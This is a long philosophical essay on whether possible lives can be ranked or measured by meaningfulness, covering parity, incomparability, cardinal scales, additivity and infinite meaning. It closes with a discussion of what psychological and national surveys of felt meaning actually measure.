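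If parity exists, the young woman can finish comparing A+ and B and find that they are on a par. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity has practical consequences that incomparability lacks. In other work she suggests that a person facing options on a par can commit to one, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to stay with it. This would explain why the young woman shouldn't keep swapping. It also fits how people often talk about a vocation, as something they took on rather than something they found to be the best option.

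Raz concludes from the small-improvement case that neither life is more meaningful, that they are not equal, and that no further relation holds between them. The young woman has good reasons for each life, but they don't settle the choice, and neither choice is a mistake. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in wartime between joining the French resistance in England and staying with his elderly mother. If neither course was at least as good as the other, he had room to decide what sort of person he would be. Raz's view is harder to accept in the case of the hack. If medicine and fiction were too different to compare, we couldn't rank the doctor above the hack either. Raz can reply that the size of the gap makes this an easy case, but Baumann asks why size should matter, and how anyone could tell how large the gap is between lives that can't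 be compared.

These explanations can overlap. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, argues that vagueness leaves room for incommensurability. He models both by treating one thing as better than another if people ought to prefer it. Two lives are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either, and it can be vague which preferences are permissible. This seems the most plausible account of the table, because some disagreement about weights is reasonable and the limits of reasonable disagreement are blurred.

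Whichever explanation is right, the young woman shouldn't choose A when she could have A+, and she has no grounds for calling either A+ or B the best. The explanations differ about why the round trip is a mistake. If the problem is ignorance or vagueness, at least one of her two swaps made her life less meaningful, even if nobody could say which. If Raz or Chang is right, neither swap did so by itself, and her mistake was making both.

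### Can lives beat each other in a circle?

A circle in the ranking would be a bigger problem than a gap, because it could leave no option unbeaten. Baumann thinks that circles are common, and describes three chess players. The first gets a great deal out of the game but does little for other people. The second gets somewhat less out of it and teaches small children to play. The third gets less again, but starts a successful programme that keeps teenagers in troubled neighbourhoods off the streets. The first player's life might be more meaningful than the teacher's, because his deeper engagement makes up for a small difference in contribution, and the teacher's might be more meaningful than the organiser's for the same reason. But the organiser contributes so much more than the first player that the difference may cross a threshold and outweigh everything else, which would make the organiser's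 life more meaningful than the first player's. Each life would then be less meaningful than one of the others, so none of them would even be maximal.

Suppose the three players score 10, 7 and 4 for engagement and 1, 3 and 5 for contribution, and gaps in contribution of more than three points count double. The rankings then form Baumann's circle. The first player beats the teacher by three points of engagement to two of contribution, and the teacher beats the organiser by the same margin. But the organiser beats the first player, because a four-point lead in contribution counts as eight and the first player leads by only six in engagement.

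The circle depends on attaching the threshold to the *gap* between two lives. If the threshold is a level of contribution that earns a bonus, the organiser has that bonus whichever life we compare with his. Any bonus large enough to put him ahead of the first player also puts him ahead of the teacher, and the circle disappears. More generally, if a life's meaning depends only on what is in that life and what it brings about, each life has its own amount and no circle can arise. Baumann could answer that a life's meaning also depends on the comparison, and Larry Temkin has defended a similar view about other values. But it would be strange if the importance of the organiser's work to his own life depended on which chess player we compared him with. Circles are therefore a weaker objection to ranking lives than the small-improvement argument, though someone who believes in them must give up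 maximal options as well as optimal ones.

### Standards that differ from person to person

So far the young woman has compared lives by standards that would apply to anyone. Subjectivists deny that there are such standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some objectivists concede to subjectivists that individuality matters to meaning, and try to explain how meaning that doesn't depend on the mind could give different people different reasons for action. Its example is Roland Kipke's *The Individuality of Meaning in Life* (2025). If meaning is individual, medicine might be more meaningful for one sister and fiction for the other, so no single ranking of lives would be correct for both.

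This is less of a problem for someone choosing her own life than for a planner, because she only has to compare lives that she could live, and she can use the standard that applies to her. The difference between the sisters also doesn't prove that there are two standards. Two people may need different shoes because their feet differ, even though a good fit means the same thing for both. Leuenberger (2026), in *The Value of Authenticity for Meaning in Life*, argues that a meaningful action contributes more to a person's life the more it is distinctively her own, and that acting authentically makes it so. The same novel could then add more meaning to one sister's life than to the other's, even though the same standard applies to both. If Kipke's individuality means that the standards themselves differ, comparisons between different people may have no answer, but each person can still compare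 the lives she could live.

Morioka (2015) argues in *Is Meaning in Life Comparable?* that ranking possible lives misses what he calls the heart of meaning in life. He thinks the central question is whether a person's life as it is has any meaning at all, which she asks in a moment of crisis. Only she can answer it, with a yes or a no, and only for the life she is actually living. She can't answer it for Einstein or for the person she would have been if she had chosen differently.

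In *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, Metz (2015) reaffirms that he means to compare lives from outside the standpoint of the people living them. He has also pointed out that parents care whether their children's lives are meaningful, and not only because this affects the meaning of their own lives. Morioka grants that people ordinarily talk this way, but says they are then talking about something else. Morioka may be right that someone in despair isn't asking for a comparison. But a woman choosing between two careers needs to compare lives she isn't yet living, and his question can't help her with that.

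### Choices that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices that change the person who makes them. Her best-known real example is having a first child. She argues that people can't know what this will be like for them until they have done it, and that it may also change what they care about most. Suppose a scientist ranks a life in the laboratory above a life built around a family. If she has a child, she may come to rank them the other way. Each life would then rank first by the standards of the woman living it, and she can't use her values to decide between them because the choice may change those values.

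An objectivist can reply that a change in what the scientist values doesn't change how meaningful the two lives are. She may not know what parenthood feels like, but she can still learn what parents do for their children and what her research is likely to achieve. This doesn't fully solve Paul's problem, because on a hybrid view it also matters how much she will care about each life, and she can't find that out simply by imagining it. Paul suggests that people can choose instead by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

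Another reply works even if meaning depends on the person's values. The scientist can keep only the comparisons she would accept both before and after the change. She would presumably rank being an attentive parent above being a neglectful one, and honest research above faking results, both times. She could no longer rank the laboratory against the family, but that comparison was already hard. The method needs to restrict which later selves count, because Sisyphus, once the gods have drugged him, would object to ranking anything above rolling stones. It is reasonable to count a later self who has learned something and to discount one whose judgment a drug has altered, though many real changes, including parenthood, may involve both learning and altered judgment.

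### How much ranking survives

Lives can still be partially ranked. Two lives can be compared if they differ in only one respect, as A and A+ do, or if one ranks higher on every reasonable weighting, as the doctor's and the novelist's lives each do against the hack's. These comparisons give the order of the lives but not the size of the gaps between them.

Such a ranking could leave most pairs of lives unranked. Suppose that meaning had four components, that a person's scores on them were unrelated, and that any weighting of them was allowed. Of two lives picked at random, one would score higher on all four only one time in eight. In reality, more pairs can be compared, partly because some weightings are unreasonable, such as one that ignores other people altogether, and can be excluded. Lives that score badly on one component also tend to score badly on others. The man who spends his life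 copying out the dictionary does nobody any good, makes nothing new and has no one to share it with, so a great many lives score higher than his on every component.

The young woman can therefore reject many lives without knowing which one is best. She strikes out every life that is less meaningful than another available one, and any that remain are maximal. But a life she strikes out may still be good. She rejects A because A+ is available, although thirty years of running a rural clinic would be a fine life by most people's standards. And if all her options are poor, at least one of them will still be maximal. A prisoner who can only choose between counting bricks and counting footsteps can't conclude that the one he picks is meaningful. To reject a life as bad, and not merely as worse than another, she needs a standard for how much meaning is enough, which even a complete ranking wouldn't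 give her.

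## Does meaning come in amounts that can be added up?

Even if the young woman choosing between medicine and fiction could rank every life open to her against every other, she would still have to choose a career without knowing which life it would lead to.

### Choosing under risk

A woman is choosing between two careers. The first would certainly give her a life that scores 5 for meaning. The second has an even chance of giving her a life that scores 9 or one that scores 0, which averages 4.5, so the first looks better. But if her scores only rank lives by meaning, any numbers in the same order would do just as well, including the squares of her scores. The first career then scores 25, and the second scores 81 or 0, which averages 40.5, so the second looks better.

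Like the young doctor weighing general practice against research, she needs a cardinal scale and not just a ranking. Degrees Celsius form such a scale for temperature. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it never changes which of two averages is higher. Squaring stretches some gaps more than others. In her first set of scores, the step from the failed career to the secure post is 5 points, and the step from the post to the successful career is 4. After squaring, the steps are 25 and 56 points.

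She therefore needs some basis for saying which set of gaps is right. Counting a natural unit, such as lives saved, would provide one, but few people think that meaning consists only in saving lives, and the thousandth rescue may add less meaning to a rescuer's life than the first. She could also compare the gaps directly, but that is easy only when one is much bigger than the other. Rating each life from 1 to 7, as people do in questionnaires, wouldn't help unless she already knew that each extra point represented the same difference in meaning.

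In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive gaps from preferences over gambles. The young woman gives the failed career 0 and the successful one 100. She then considers gambles between those two, and finds the chance of success at which she would be indifferent between the gamble and the secure post. If that chance is 60 per cent, the post scores 60. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for all her options if her preferences meet a few conditions:

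- She can compare any two options, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If she prefers one option to another, she also prefers a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, when whatever happens otherwise is the same.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Her preferences then determine the scores, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Someone who can't rank the doctor's life against the novelist's doesn't meet the first condition, so the method gives her a range of scores at best.

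Even a full set of scores might not measure meaning. Imagine that the young woman's sister agrees with her about how meaningful the three lives would be, but hates the thought of failure. She would give up the secure post only for at least an 80 per cent chance of success, so her score for the post is 80. The sisters seem to differ only in how they feel about risk. Telling them both to care only about meaning would stop money or comfort from affecting their answers, but one would still be more cautious. The method measures how much each sister wants a life, given her attitude to risk.

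John Broome has defended a reply to this kind of worry about goodness in general. He suggests that our idea of how much better one thing is than another comes from how we weigh such differences against each other, including when we decide which risks are worth taking. If this is also true of meaning, the sisters do disagree about the lives, and at least one of them has misjudged how large a risk the successful career is worth. The reply makes the gaps depend on what people *ought* to prefer, which is better than making them depend on what people happen to prefer. But it gives the post an exact score only if there is an exact chance of success at which the gamble becomes worth taking, which is as hard to believe in as an exactly correct weight for creative work.

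### Does Metz's theory give amounts?

A theory of what makes lives meaningful might supply the gaps without any gambles. Metz's fundamentality theory sounds promising because he states it in terms of more and less. He summarises it at the start of *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (2015), a collection of essays on his work edited by Morioka. The things he counts as fundamental include a person's character; gravity and light, which explain much about the human environment; and communication and labour, which explain much about how the species developed. On his account, people gain great meaning by using reason in a sophisticated way to discover, protect or express appreciation of such conditions.

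In its basic form, the theory is that a life is more meaningful the more the person uses her reason and directs it positively towards these conditions. In the full version, opposing what threatens the conditions also counts, and she must not violate certain moral constraints against degrading sacrifice. The worse parts of her life should also cause better parts towards its end, in a way that makes a compelling and ideally original story. Working against the fundamental conditions takes meaning away, and so do flaws in the story.

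A statement of the form "the more of this, the more of that" gives a direction but no amounts. The longer a child grows, the taller she gets, but we can't work out from this how much taller she will be next year. Meaning in Metz's theory also depends on at least two things that can increase, the quality of the reasoning and how fundamental its object is. A competent physicist might study space-time, while a brilliant teacher understands and develops the characters of thirty children. If the physicist's subject is more fundamental and the teacher's thinking is more sophisticated, the theory as stated doesn't rank them, so it yields only a partial order.

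Baumann quotes Metz as saying that people can make "roughly cardinal" measurements of how meaningful different times in a life are, and could conceivably add them up to estimate whether the life is meaningful overall. In his replies to critics, Metz says he doesn't merely rank lives. He thinks a caring profession promises much more meaning than counting blades of grass, and that his middle age as a teacher, lover and father is much more meaningful than his years as a depressed teenager dependent on drugs. Baumann answers that lives have no common scale of meaning, so there are no units to add.

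Metz doesn't need exact units for every purpose, though, because "much more" gives a rough idea of the size of a gap. Suppose the failed career scores 0 and the successful one 9, where both numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. If the young woman knows only that the secure post lies between 6 and 8, she should turn down an even gamble between the two careers, which averages 4.5. If the post lies between 3 and 6, she can't tell whether to take the gamble. Rough amounts can therefore settle a choice when the gamble is clearly better or worse than the alternative, but not when the two are close. But these amounts come from judgments about particular lives, and the theory's "more" doesn't supply those judgments.

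### Where is zero?

The young woman can put zero anywhere when she compares gambles, but not when she adds up scores. Suppose we score a life year by year. Three years at 4 points make 12, and five years at 3 points make 15, so the longer life has the higher total. If we move the zero up by two points, the yearly scores become 2 and 1, and the shorter life has the higher total, 6 to 5. Anyone who wants to add up the meaning in lives of different lengths has to know which score represents no meaning at all.

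One way to find zero on a scale of meaning is to ask what would take meaning away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes anti-meaning as the negative half of a two-sided scale, so anything that neither adds nor removes meaning, such as oversleeping, scores zero. Woodard's doubts about anti-meaning don't affect this point, because anti-meaning would locate zero even if it consisted of more familiar kinds of badness.

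Campbell and Nyholm sketch four theories of anti-meaning to match leading theories of meaning. Their general idea is easy to apply. If meaning comes from caring, as Frankfurt holds, a natural opposite is spending one's days on what one loathes. If it comes from promoting objective value, the opposite is promoting what is objectively bad. For a hybrid theorist such as Wolf, the clearest opposite is being attracted to something worthless or evil, as the young man who found his purpose in the SS was. On Metz's theory, the opposite is using reason against the fundamental conditions, for example by planning the destruction of a community.

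The zero point differs between these theories. Consider a clerk who processes deportation orders and feels nothing about them either way. An objectivist would probably say that the work subtracts meaning from his life. On a theory that requires attraction to evil for negative meaning, the work counts as zero because he isn't attracted to anything. We would have to choose between these theories before we could add up the meaning in the clerk's life over the years.

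We would also have to decide whether achievement can cancel harm. Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, which led to fertilisers that help feed billions of people. He also directed Germany's use of chlorine gas in the First World War. If his chemistry adds 9 points and the gas subtracts 4, his life scores 5, the same as the life of a decent local doctor who harmed nobody. If the gas subtracts 9, his life scores zero, the same as the life of someone who slept through all of it. A single total leaves out a difference that most people would want to know about before choosing either life.

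Metz's full theory treats harm in two ways. Working against the fundamental conditions subtracts meaning, so a large enough achievement can outweigh it. But an achievement that violates the constraint on degrading sacrifice seems to add no meaning at all, however great it is. Haber's fertiliser would still count, because he didn't need the gas to make it, but a doctor's important discovery would not count if it came from experimenting on prisoners. The people Prinzing and colleagues surveyed seem to be even stricter, since they thought no amount of fulfilment made up for wickedness. A maximiser who finds subtraction too crude could keep separate totals for good and harm, and prefer one life to another only when it does at least as well on both and better on one. However, she would then be unable to rank many lives that a single total ranks.

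### Lives with the same parts in a different order

A value is additive if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Parts of a life can be meaningful or meaningless. In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz gives the example of a period when someone engages in prostitution to feed a drug addiction, which can be meaningless even if the person's life as a whole isn't. But Johan Brännmark objected in 2003 to treating a life as a mere "container" for meaningful parts that we assess separately.

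A life whose three stages score 2, 4 and 6 for meaning has the same total as one whose stages score 6, 4 and 2, yet many people judge the rising life to be more meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Frances Kamm and Dale Dorsey for the idea that a life has more meaning if its meaningful parts come at the end than if the same amount comes earlier. J. David Velleman made a similar claim about well-being, comparing a life that improves from a deprived childhood to a contented old age with one that gets worse over time.

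This example doesn't refute additivity, because a sum can give later stages more weight. If the first stage counts half, the second counts once and the third counts one and a half times, the rising life scores 14 and the falling one 10. At most, the example rules out equal weights. Kant wrote his great works later in life than Hume did, but Hasko von Kriegstein, writing in Morioka's collection, doesn't think this made Kant's life more meaningful. He suspects that improvement matters to well-being but not to meaning. He seems to be right about Kant and Hume. When a rising life does seem more meaningful, it is usually because the later stages grew out of the earlier ones.

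Variety is a more serious problem for additivity. Metz uses the film *Groundhog Day*, in which Bill Murray's character repeatedly relives the same day and learns to fill it with good deeds. Metz thinks that repeating even a very meaningful day for ever would give him a less meaningful life than moving on. Suppose that a life has two halves, each spent on medicine or music, and that mixing the two makes a life more meaningful. Then medicine followed by music is more meaningful than medicine followed by medicine. The first halves are the same, so on any additive measure music must score more than medicine in the second half. But music followed by medicine is also more meaningful than music followed by music, so medicine must score more than music in the second half. No weights can make both true, so if variety matters in this way, meaning isn't additive.

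Von Kriegstein thinks that Murray's character suffers mainly from boredom, which we can count against each boring day. He imagines a doctor who spends her whole life curing malaria and never tires of it, and he doubts that her life would have been more meaningful if she had also cured yellow fever or looked at great art. Metz disagrees about yellow fever, but he accepts that variety as such probably isn't what matters and now proposes development instead. He thinks a doctor who keeps finding cheaper ways to treat malaria has a more meaningful life than one who repeats the same treatment. On this view, how much meaning a year adds to her life still depends on what she did in the years before.

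Redemption has the same structure. In another of Metz's examples, a woman who sold sex to pay for drugs overcomes her addiction and becomes a counsellor for people in the same position, and her past helps her do the job well. Velleman compares two people who go through ten bad years of marriage and then become happy. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, while the other's marriage matures because of its troubles. Both lives may contain the same amounts of happiness and misery, but the second person's bad years weren't wasted. Several philosophers, including Antti Kauppinen in "Meaningfulness and Time" (2012), connect meaning with this kind of pattern, where the good parts of a life grow out of the bad ones.

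Von Kriegstein accepts that redemption adds meaning but denies that this makes a life's meaning more than the sum of the meaning in its parts. He uses Thomas Hurka's distinction between two ways a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately. The parts may keep their values while the whole has an extra value of its own, or the parts may become more valuable because of how they are related. Suppose that the years of addiction would score −3 by themselves, the years of counselling would score 6, and the connection between them is worth 2. The total is 5 whether we add the 2 to the whole life or say that the addiction became less meaningless and the counselling more meaningful, and score them −2 and 7.

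Von Kriegstein prefers to revise the scores of the parts. Metz replies that if he were the counsellor looking back, he would first notice the story of having made something good out of something bad, and would not just score two periods and add them. This dispute matters little to a maximiser as long as she counts the 2 points only once. Von Kriegstein's revision does let the parts add up, but the sum is less useful than an ordinary one. Adding is convenient when we can score each part before combining them, and here nobody can score the counselling without knowing about the addiction.

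### How much does the whole matter?

Some philosophers hold that only a whole life can be meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that any judgment about a part of a life is provisional. Taking an axe from a madman seems to add meaning to a person's life, until we learn that the person only wanted to steal the axe, or that the madman then fetched a machine gun and did more harm with it. To judge the act, we need to know its motive and consequences, but not the person's whole biography. Von Kriegstein makes the same point about the counsellor, whose redemption we can see from two episodes.

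Metz concedes this about the counsellor, but argues that if relations between some parts of a life can have meaning, there is little reason to deny that relations running through all of it can too. A good biography may show how every later stage grew out of childhood, as *Citizen Kane* does with the word "Rosebud". Metz hopes to see "a forest and not merely trees" on his deathbed. Weinberg, by contrast, thinks a life as a whole can't have a point, even though its parts can.

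Galen Strawson denies that stories matter to meaning at all, arguing that some people don't experience their lives as stories and live no worse for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people have to see their lives as narratives, but a weaker one to the redemption example, because the counsellor can use what she learned as an addict without ever thinking of it as part of a story. Helena de Bres objects instead that the story someone tells or could tell about a life is what matters, not the relations between the events themselves.

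Consequentialists about meaning judge a life by the good it does for the world and ignore the life's shape. Metz thinks it is better for someone's work to benefit 5,000 people now and another 5,000 in the next generation than to benefit 10,000 now and nobody later. A consequentialist who counts only the benefits would consider the two equal. This view makes meaning much easier to add up, provided that the benefits themselves can be added.

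Even if consequentialists are wrong and the shape of a life matters, a person can still maximise meaning by comparing whole lives. A cook can likewise look for the best three-course menu without believing that its quality is the sum of the qualities of the dishes. If meaning is additive, a woman of forty who is comparing two possible futures can ignore her past, except where it affects what those futures would be like, because the meaning she has already gained adds the same amount to both. If the shape of her life matters, her past can itself change which future is better. Counselling might be the best choice for a former addict and accountancy for another woman, even if both would be equally good at both jobs.

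A maximiser who counts both parts and wholes also needs to know how to trade one against the other. Metz holds that we must weigh the two and add them together "in some way", which leaves the rate open. David Blumenfeld, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, gives the whole absolute priority, so the parts matter only when comparing lives with equally good overall shapes. This rule is easy to apply when the outcomes are certain, but under it a doctor should abandon thousands of patients for a slightly more satisfying final chapter of life. The rule is even harder to accept under risk, since any chance of a better shape, however small, would outweigh a certain and enormous gain in the parts. It therefore breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition, and no single set of scores can represent it.

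### Meaning as becoming more fulfilled

Parmer defends a subjectivist view on which a person's life becomes more meaningful for her while she is becoming more fulfilled, and not because of how fulfilled she already is. He defines being fulfilled by something as caring about it and doing what that care disposes one to do, which doesn't require feeling fulfilled. She must be aiming to do something well. Doing it well must itself benefit what she cares about, such as a friend or the practice of music, and must require her to care more deeply or richly than she has so far, or to do more. Parmer leaves open whether objective value is another source of meaning.

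Parmer's main example is Sophie, who takes up philosophy after reading Nietzsche and Kierkegaard as a student. As she learns what the work involves, including long spells in archives and arguments that her opponents can reasonably resist, she stops caring about it. She decides to persist for a while because philosophy has mattered to her so much for so long. Parmer thinks persisting makes her life more meaningful for her than giving up would, even if a truck kills her before she starts to care again. In that case, the meaning can't depend on later fulfilment, because she never reaches it.

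Parmer also compares two pianists. The journeyman is still learning to play in new ways and to care about music more deeply. The master plays superbly, but neither her playing nor her care for it will ever change again. Parmer thinks that continuing to play adds meaning only to the journeyman's life. The master's life is already very meaningful for her, but he thinks she could reasonably envy the journeyman and have a midlife crisis. If we scored each year by its level of fulfilment and added the scores, the master's unchanging years would count for more than the journeyman's, the opposite of Parmer's verdict.

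Parmer suggests that the degree of meaning depends on how long a person can go on becoming more fulfilled through an activity. Players of flip cup, a drinking game, soon have nothing left to learn. Philosophy, mathematics and music can be open-ended, partly because their masters keep changing what counts as doing them well, and so they make a maximally meaningful life possible. This suggestion would help anyone who wants to add up meaning, because time has a natural unit and a real zero, so ten years of becoming more fulfilled and another twenty make thirty.

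Measuring meaning by time alone gives strange results, however. Someone who needs thirty years to learn what another person learns in ten would gain three times as much meaning from learning it. Parmer could say that quick learners usually move on to something new, as Mozart did, but some stop. A person who kept losing her passion for music and slowly recovering it might also score higher than one who never lost it. This is hard to rule out because Sophie, who once cared a great deal about philosophy, would also only be regaining what she had. Parmer says the idea of becoming more fulfilled to a greater extent needs further analysis. It probably has to include how far a person progresses as well as how long she takes, and nobody has a unit for the depth and richness of caring.

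### Infinite amounts

If meaning adds up over time, an endless life might contain an infinite amount of it. T. J. Mawson describes the greatest kind of meaning as infinite, and he and other supernaturalists argue that if a finite life of love, enquiry and creativity has some meaning, an eternal one would have far more. Metz objects that this amount is "too big", because it is then hard to see how a finite life such as Einstein's could count as meaningful by comparison.

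Metz's objection works if a meaningful life needs a decent share of the meaning that is possible, because any finite amount is a negligible share of an infinite one. But people don't usually judge lives that way. A woman with ten million pounds is rich even though there is no limit to how much money a person could have. Similarly, whether Einstein's life was meaningful depends on how far its meaning was above zero, or above whatever level is enough.

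Infinite meaning causes more trouble for someone choosing under risk. If an eternal life has infinite meaning, even a one-in-a-million chance of it has an infinite average, provided that no outcome is infinitely bad. Someone who chooses by averages would then prefer that chance to any finite life she could be sure of, and would have no reason to prefer a 90 per cent chance of eternal life to a one-in-a-million chance. To avoid this, she would have to stop choosing by averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an opposing worry, that a world with God might offer no net gain in meaning, because if pleasing God would add greatly to a life's meaning, displeasing God would presumably take away just as much.

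An eternal life doesn't have to contain infinite meaning, even if meaning is additive. If the first century adds 1 unit of meaning and every later century adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 2. Something like this might happen if an endless life became repetitive, as several philosophers fear it would. And if the shape of a life matters, its meaning isn't just the sum of the meaning in each century.

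Lives that differ in meaning can also have the same infinite total. An eternal life that gains 2 units of meaning every year and one that gains 1 unit both have infinite totals, but it is reasonable to call the first more meaningful because it gains more each year. The same kind of comparison answers Quentin Smith's argument that nobody can add value to a universe that already contains an infinite amount. If a doctor cures her patient, the world can have everything of value it would have had without the cure, plus a healthy patient, which makes it better even though the total is the same.

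## What do surveys of meaning in life measure?

Philosophers have no agreed unit of meaning, but psychologists have been scoring it since the 1960s. People answer on a scale from 1 to 7 or 0 to 10, and researchers average the answers across students, towns or whole countries. These scores measure felt meaning. A planner would need to know how well they measure it, and how felt meaning relates to the meaning she wants to maximise.

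### The questionnaires

The best-known instrument is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire. Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, designed it to replace older tests that mixed up meaning with mood. Those tests included statements about having seriously considered suicide and about feeling really good about one's life, so a depressed person would score badly whatever she thought about meaning. In one study, scores on the older Purpose in Life Test had a correlation of −0.78 with negative feelings. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores don't rise or fall together.)

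Steger and colleagues wrote 83 statements, dropped those that were unclear or mentioned feelings, and gave 151 psychology students the remaining 44. The answers fell mainly into two groups, and the researchers settled on ten statements after testing another 154 students. Five are about the *presence* of meaning, such as "I understand my life's meaning" and "My life has a clear sense of purpose". The other five are about the *search* for it, such as "I am searching for meaning in my life". People rate each statement from 1, "absolutely untrue", to 7, "absolutely true". According to UC San Diego's scoring guide, the presence and search ratings are averaged separately and not combined.

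The instructions say that the questions are very subjective and have no right or wrong answers. Steger and colleagues wanted people to apply their own criteria for meaning, because the Purpose in Life Test had built in values such as excitement and responsibility, and people who didn't share them got low scores. But when people use their own criteria, two people with the same score may be rating different things. The vaccine researcher and the stonemason might both give themselves a 6, she because of the lives she saves and he because his life fits together.

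In the last of their studies, 70 people filled in the questionnaire twice, a month apart, and at least three people who knew them filled it in about them. The first and second presence scores correlated at 0.70, so the scores are fairly stable. People's own scores correlated with their friends' ratings at only 0.28 the first time and 0.39 the second. For satisfaction with life, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42. Friends can't see how someone feels about her existence, so low agreement isn't a serious fault in a measure of felt meaning, but it suggests that the presence score doesn't reflect anything very visible about a person's life.

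Presence of meaning and search for meaning were only weakly correlated (−0.24), so some people search for meaning even when they already have it. Steger and colleagues suggest that Gandhi and Malcolm X had a great sense of purpose and kept looking for a deeper understanding of it. A person with a high presence score may therefore still want more meaning.

Other scales measure coherence, purpose and mattering (or significance) separately. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) built a short scale for each component and a fourth for overall judgments such as "My life as a whole has meaning". They worded some statements positively and some negatively, so that people who tend to agree with any statement score in the middle instead of at the top. Baylor University's *Self Reflection Worksheet Meaning in Life* (2024) adapts the statements to cover a single week. A student rates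 whether she could make sense of what happened to her (coherence), whether she knew what she was trying to accomplish (purpose), and whether her existence mattered "even in the grand scheme of the universe" (mattering).

### The worthwhile question

Governments use much shorter surveys. Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people in Britain how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It also asks three questions about their satisfaction with life, happiness yesterday and anxiety yesterday. ONS treats the four answers as measures of distinct aspects of well-being, so it doesn't combine them into one score.

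Few people give low answers. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) reports that 3.9 per cent of adults had a low sense that what they do is worthwhile (a score of 4 or less) in October to December 2025, with no change from the year before. But in another survey, of 3,236 adults in February 2026, ONS (2026) found that 9 per cent scored low, including 14 per cent of those aged 16 to 29 and 6 per cent of those aged 70 and over.

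ONS believes that such gaps between its surveys arise mainly from the way people answer, so this one doesn't mean that people's lives became less worthwhile over the winter. Most respondents to the second survey fill in a form online, while those in the main series have talked to an interviewer, and people may not like to tell a stranger that what they do is pointless. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) also found that people reported higher well-being by telephone than face to face. For the worthwhile question, though, that difference is tiny. In 2019 the average was 7.88 by telephone and 7.87 in person. The evidence about online answers is limited. When ONS compared telephone and online answers within the second survey in 2020, it found no significant difference, but few people had answered by telephone.

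The share of people with low scores is more than twice as high in one survey as in the other, but it did not change in either survey over a year. A planner would have to keep the survey method fixed before she could credit any change in these figures to her policies. ONS itself treats the worthwhile question as secondary. The seven measures in its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) do not include it, though they do include satisfaction with life, which averaged 7.5 in early 2026.

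### Felt meaning and happiness

If felt meaning were the same as happiness, there would be little point in measuring both. Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013), in *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, tested whether the two differ by giving 397 American adults three surveys over about a month. Happiness and felt meaning had correlations of 0.63 and 0.70. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in felt meaning that goes with variation in happiness, which is between 40 and 49 per cent. Some of the rest is noise, since the presence score in Steger's questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.70 with itself a month later, although the comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ.

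Baumeister and colleagues found that satisfying one's needs and wants was associated with happiness but was largely irrelevant to meaning. Worry, stress, anxiety and thinking about the future were associated with more meaning and less happiness. Jennifer Aaker, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2014) that happiness was associated with being a taker and meaningfulness with being a giver.

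These findings are easy to misread because the researchers held happiness constant when they looked for predictors of meaning. Suppose, using invented figures, that worry has a correlation of −0.4 with happiness and none with meaning, and that happiness and meaning have a correlation of 0.65. Among people who are equally happy, worriers will then tend to have more meaning, because something must be offsetting their worry and a sense of meaning is a likely candidate. Worry would have a positive coefficient of about 0.31 as a predictor of meaning, even though worriers overall find their lives no more meaningful than other people do. The study is therefore not evidence that worrying more would make life more meaningful.

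A review in The Psychologist adds that the findings are specific to North America and depend on what the participants took "happy" and "meaningful" to mean. The researchers said they wanted to generate ideas for others to verify. The list of what predicts happiness and what predicts meaning is less secure than the general conclusion that the two differ. That conclusion looks safe, since Dutch respondents in a study by Berendsen and colleagues also treated them differently when they rated other people's lives.

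### Which component counts most?

Costin and Vignoles asked which of coherence, purpose and mattering best predicts the overall judgment that one's life has meaning. They developed their scales with 314 social media users. *Meaning In Life Scientific Measures* (2024), a guide from the International Positive Psychology Association, reports that mattering has consistently been the strongest predictor in studies that use these scales. But the order may depend on how researchers approach the subject. When people rate how much meaning they get from particular ideas about themselves and the world, purpose comes first and mattering second.

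If the result holds up, it is awkward for philosophers like Benatar, who think that human lives don't matter on a cosmic scale. The mattering statements are about that scale, so some people's sense of meaning would depend on a belief that Benatar regards as false. Learning about astronomy might then lower their scores without changing anything else in their lives. But part of the correlation may come from people answering nearly the same question twice, since "My existence matters" is much closer in wording to "My life has meaning" than "I can make sense of what happens to me" is.

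The evidence doesn't establish that making people feel that they matter would make their lives feel more meaningful, because a general sense that life is meaningful could also lead people to feel that they matter.

### Why do poorer countries report more meaning?

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) used a Gallup poll in which roughly 140,000 people in 132 countries answered yes or no to whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. Religion accounted for much of the difference, since poorer countries tend to be more religious. Countries where fewer people reported meaning had higher suicide rates.

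The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first results in 2025, found something similar with better questions. It surveyed over 200,000 people in 22 countries and is meant to follow them for several years. Participants answered the British worthwhile question and rated how well they understood their purpose in life, both on a scale from 0 to 10. These scales leave more room for differences between countries than the Gallup question, to which around nine in ten people said yes. Many of the richer countries scored lower on meaning and purpose than one would expect from their wealth.

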